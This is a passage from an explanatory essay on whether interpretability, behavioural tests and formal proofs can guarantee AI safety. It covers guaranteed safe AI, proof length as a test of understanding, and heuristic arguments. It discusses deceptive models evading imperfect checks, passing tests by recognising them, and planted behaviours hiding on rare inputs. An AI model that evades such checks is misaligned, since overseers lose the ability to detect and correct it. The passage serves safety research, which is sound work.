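Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are likely to detect deceptive models with very high reliability. He recommended using both, so that a model would have to get past several imperfect checks. If one check misses 20% of dangerous models and another misses 30%, the two together would miss 6%, provided their failures are independent. A model that can evade one check might be more likely to evade the other, so the real figure could be much higher. Combining checks gives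 only a probability of catching a problem, which falls short of worst-case inspection.

Large research teams have moved in the same direction. Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into parts, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that people investigating misbehaviour need to know why a model acted as it did.

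These are mostly questions about single outputs or known kinds of misbehaviour, and best-case tools are often enough to answer them. The shift seems sensible given what the tools can do, and it resembles the change of aims that Ratti observed in biology. However, it means that claims that a system never behaves in a certain way have less support than the field's founders hoped to provide.

### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

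Some researchers want to prove all-cases claims without first understanding the network. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

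The AI system can remain opaque. It might propose a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small checker would reject any plan whose proof failed. The checker would work like the separate program in front of the bank, but on a much larger scale. For the payment company, the world model would have to include the clerks, the phone calls and the impostors, which the engine's own rules leave out. With good figures for how often clerks make mistakes, the company could prove a limit on how often it would pay an impostor.

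Andrew Dickson objected in the same year that such proofs are about symbols and apply to the world only if the model is accurate. People can write down exactly how a program behaves but not how a human body does, so nobody could prove a new molecule harmless by modelling everything it might do in the body. Even with a perfect set of laws, predictions would require detailed measurements of the starting state, which are usually impossible to get.

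Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as reliable as the world model behind it. They suggest models that represent their own uncertainty, so that a proof covers a range of ways the world might be. A wider range makes the proof safer to rely on, but also rules out more actions, including useful ones. If the company assumed that any phone call might reach an impostor, it could never pay anyone.

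The AI-written proofs of 2026 have weakened one practical objection, that nobody could produce proofs long enough for such a scheme. They do not answer Dickson's main point, because checking a proof does not establish whether the world model is true. The proposal therefore looks strongest where people have built the relevant world themselves, as with software and computer chips, and weakest for a specification such as "causes no harm to anyone".

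### Shorter proofs from better understanding

A different line of research tries to prove things about the network itself. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied very small networks that read a list of numbers and output the largest. If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64<sup>4</sup> possible lists, or about 16.8 million. A computer can run the network on all of them, which proves exactly how often it is right without anyone having to understand how it works.

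The researchers then worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives more weight to larger numbers in the list and then copies the number with the most weight. A proof can use this to cover many lists at once. If the network gets the answer right when the other numbers interfere as much as they can, it will also get it right on every easier list with the same largest number. The work for one such proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and 64<sup>3</sup> is only about 262,000. Trying every list takes at least 64 times as much work each time the list gets one number longer.

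Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees. Proof length is therefore a useful test of an explanation, because someone who understands a network should be able to prove something about it with less work than trying every input.

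Their theorems state that a network is right on at least some percentage of all possible lists. This means that its outputs are usually sound, and because the guarantee does not depend on trials, a network could not pass by recognising a test. The guarantee is still weaker than a claim that the network is never wrong. At 99.9%, it would leave more than 16,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, and a planted behaviour could occur on just one of them.

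The main obstacle was an accumulation of small errors. A real network only roughly follows the simple explanation of how it works, and a proof has to allow for all the deviations adding up in the worst way. Suppose there are 1,000 deviations, each of 0.01 in one direction or the other. If their directions are random, they largely cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.3. Without information about their directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. The guarantee can become worthless even though the network almost always gets the right answer.

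In a 2025 conference paper, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues, including Gross, applied the method to networks that combine pairs of rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. The proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Explanations from earlier research on the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee, which suggests they left out something important.

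A factor of three on 14,400 cases is far less than a language model would need. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>5176</sup> possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Trying them all is impossible, so any proof would have to rely almost entirely on understanding.

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed a less demanding standard based on heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In the example above, this method gives an expected total error of about 0.3 instead of 10. But people may have to revise this estimate, and deliberately planted behaviour could consist of the kind of hidden connection that the assumption of independence rules out.
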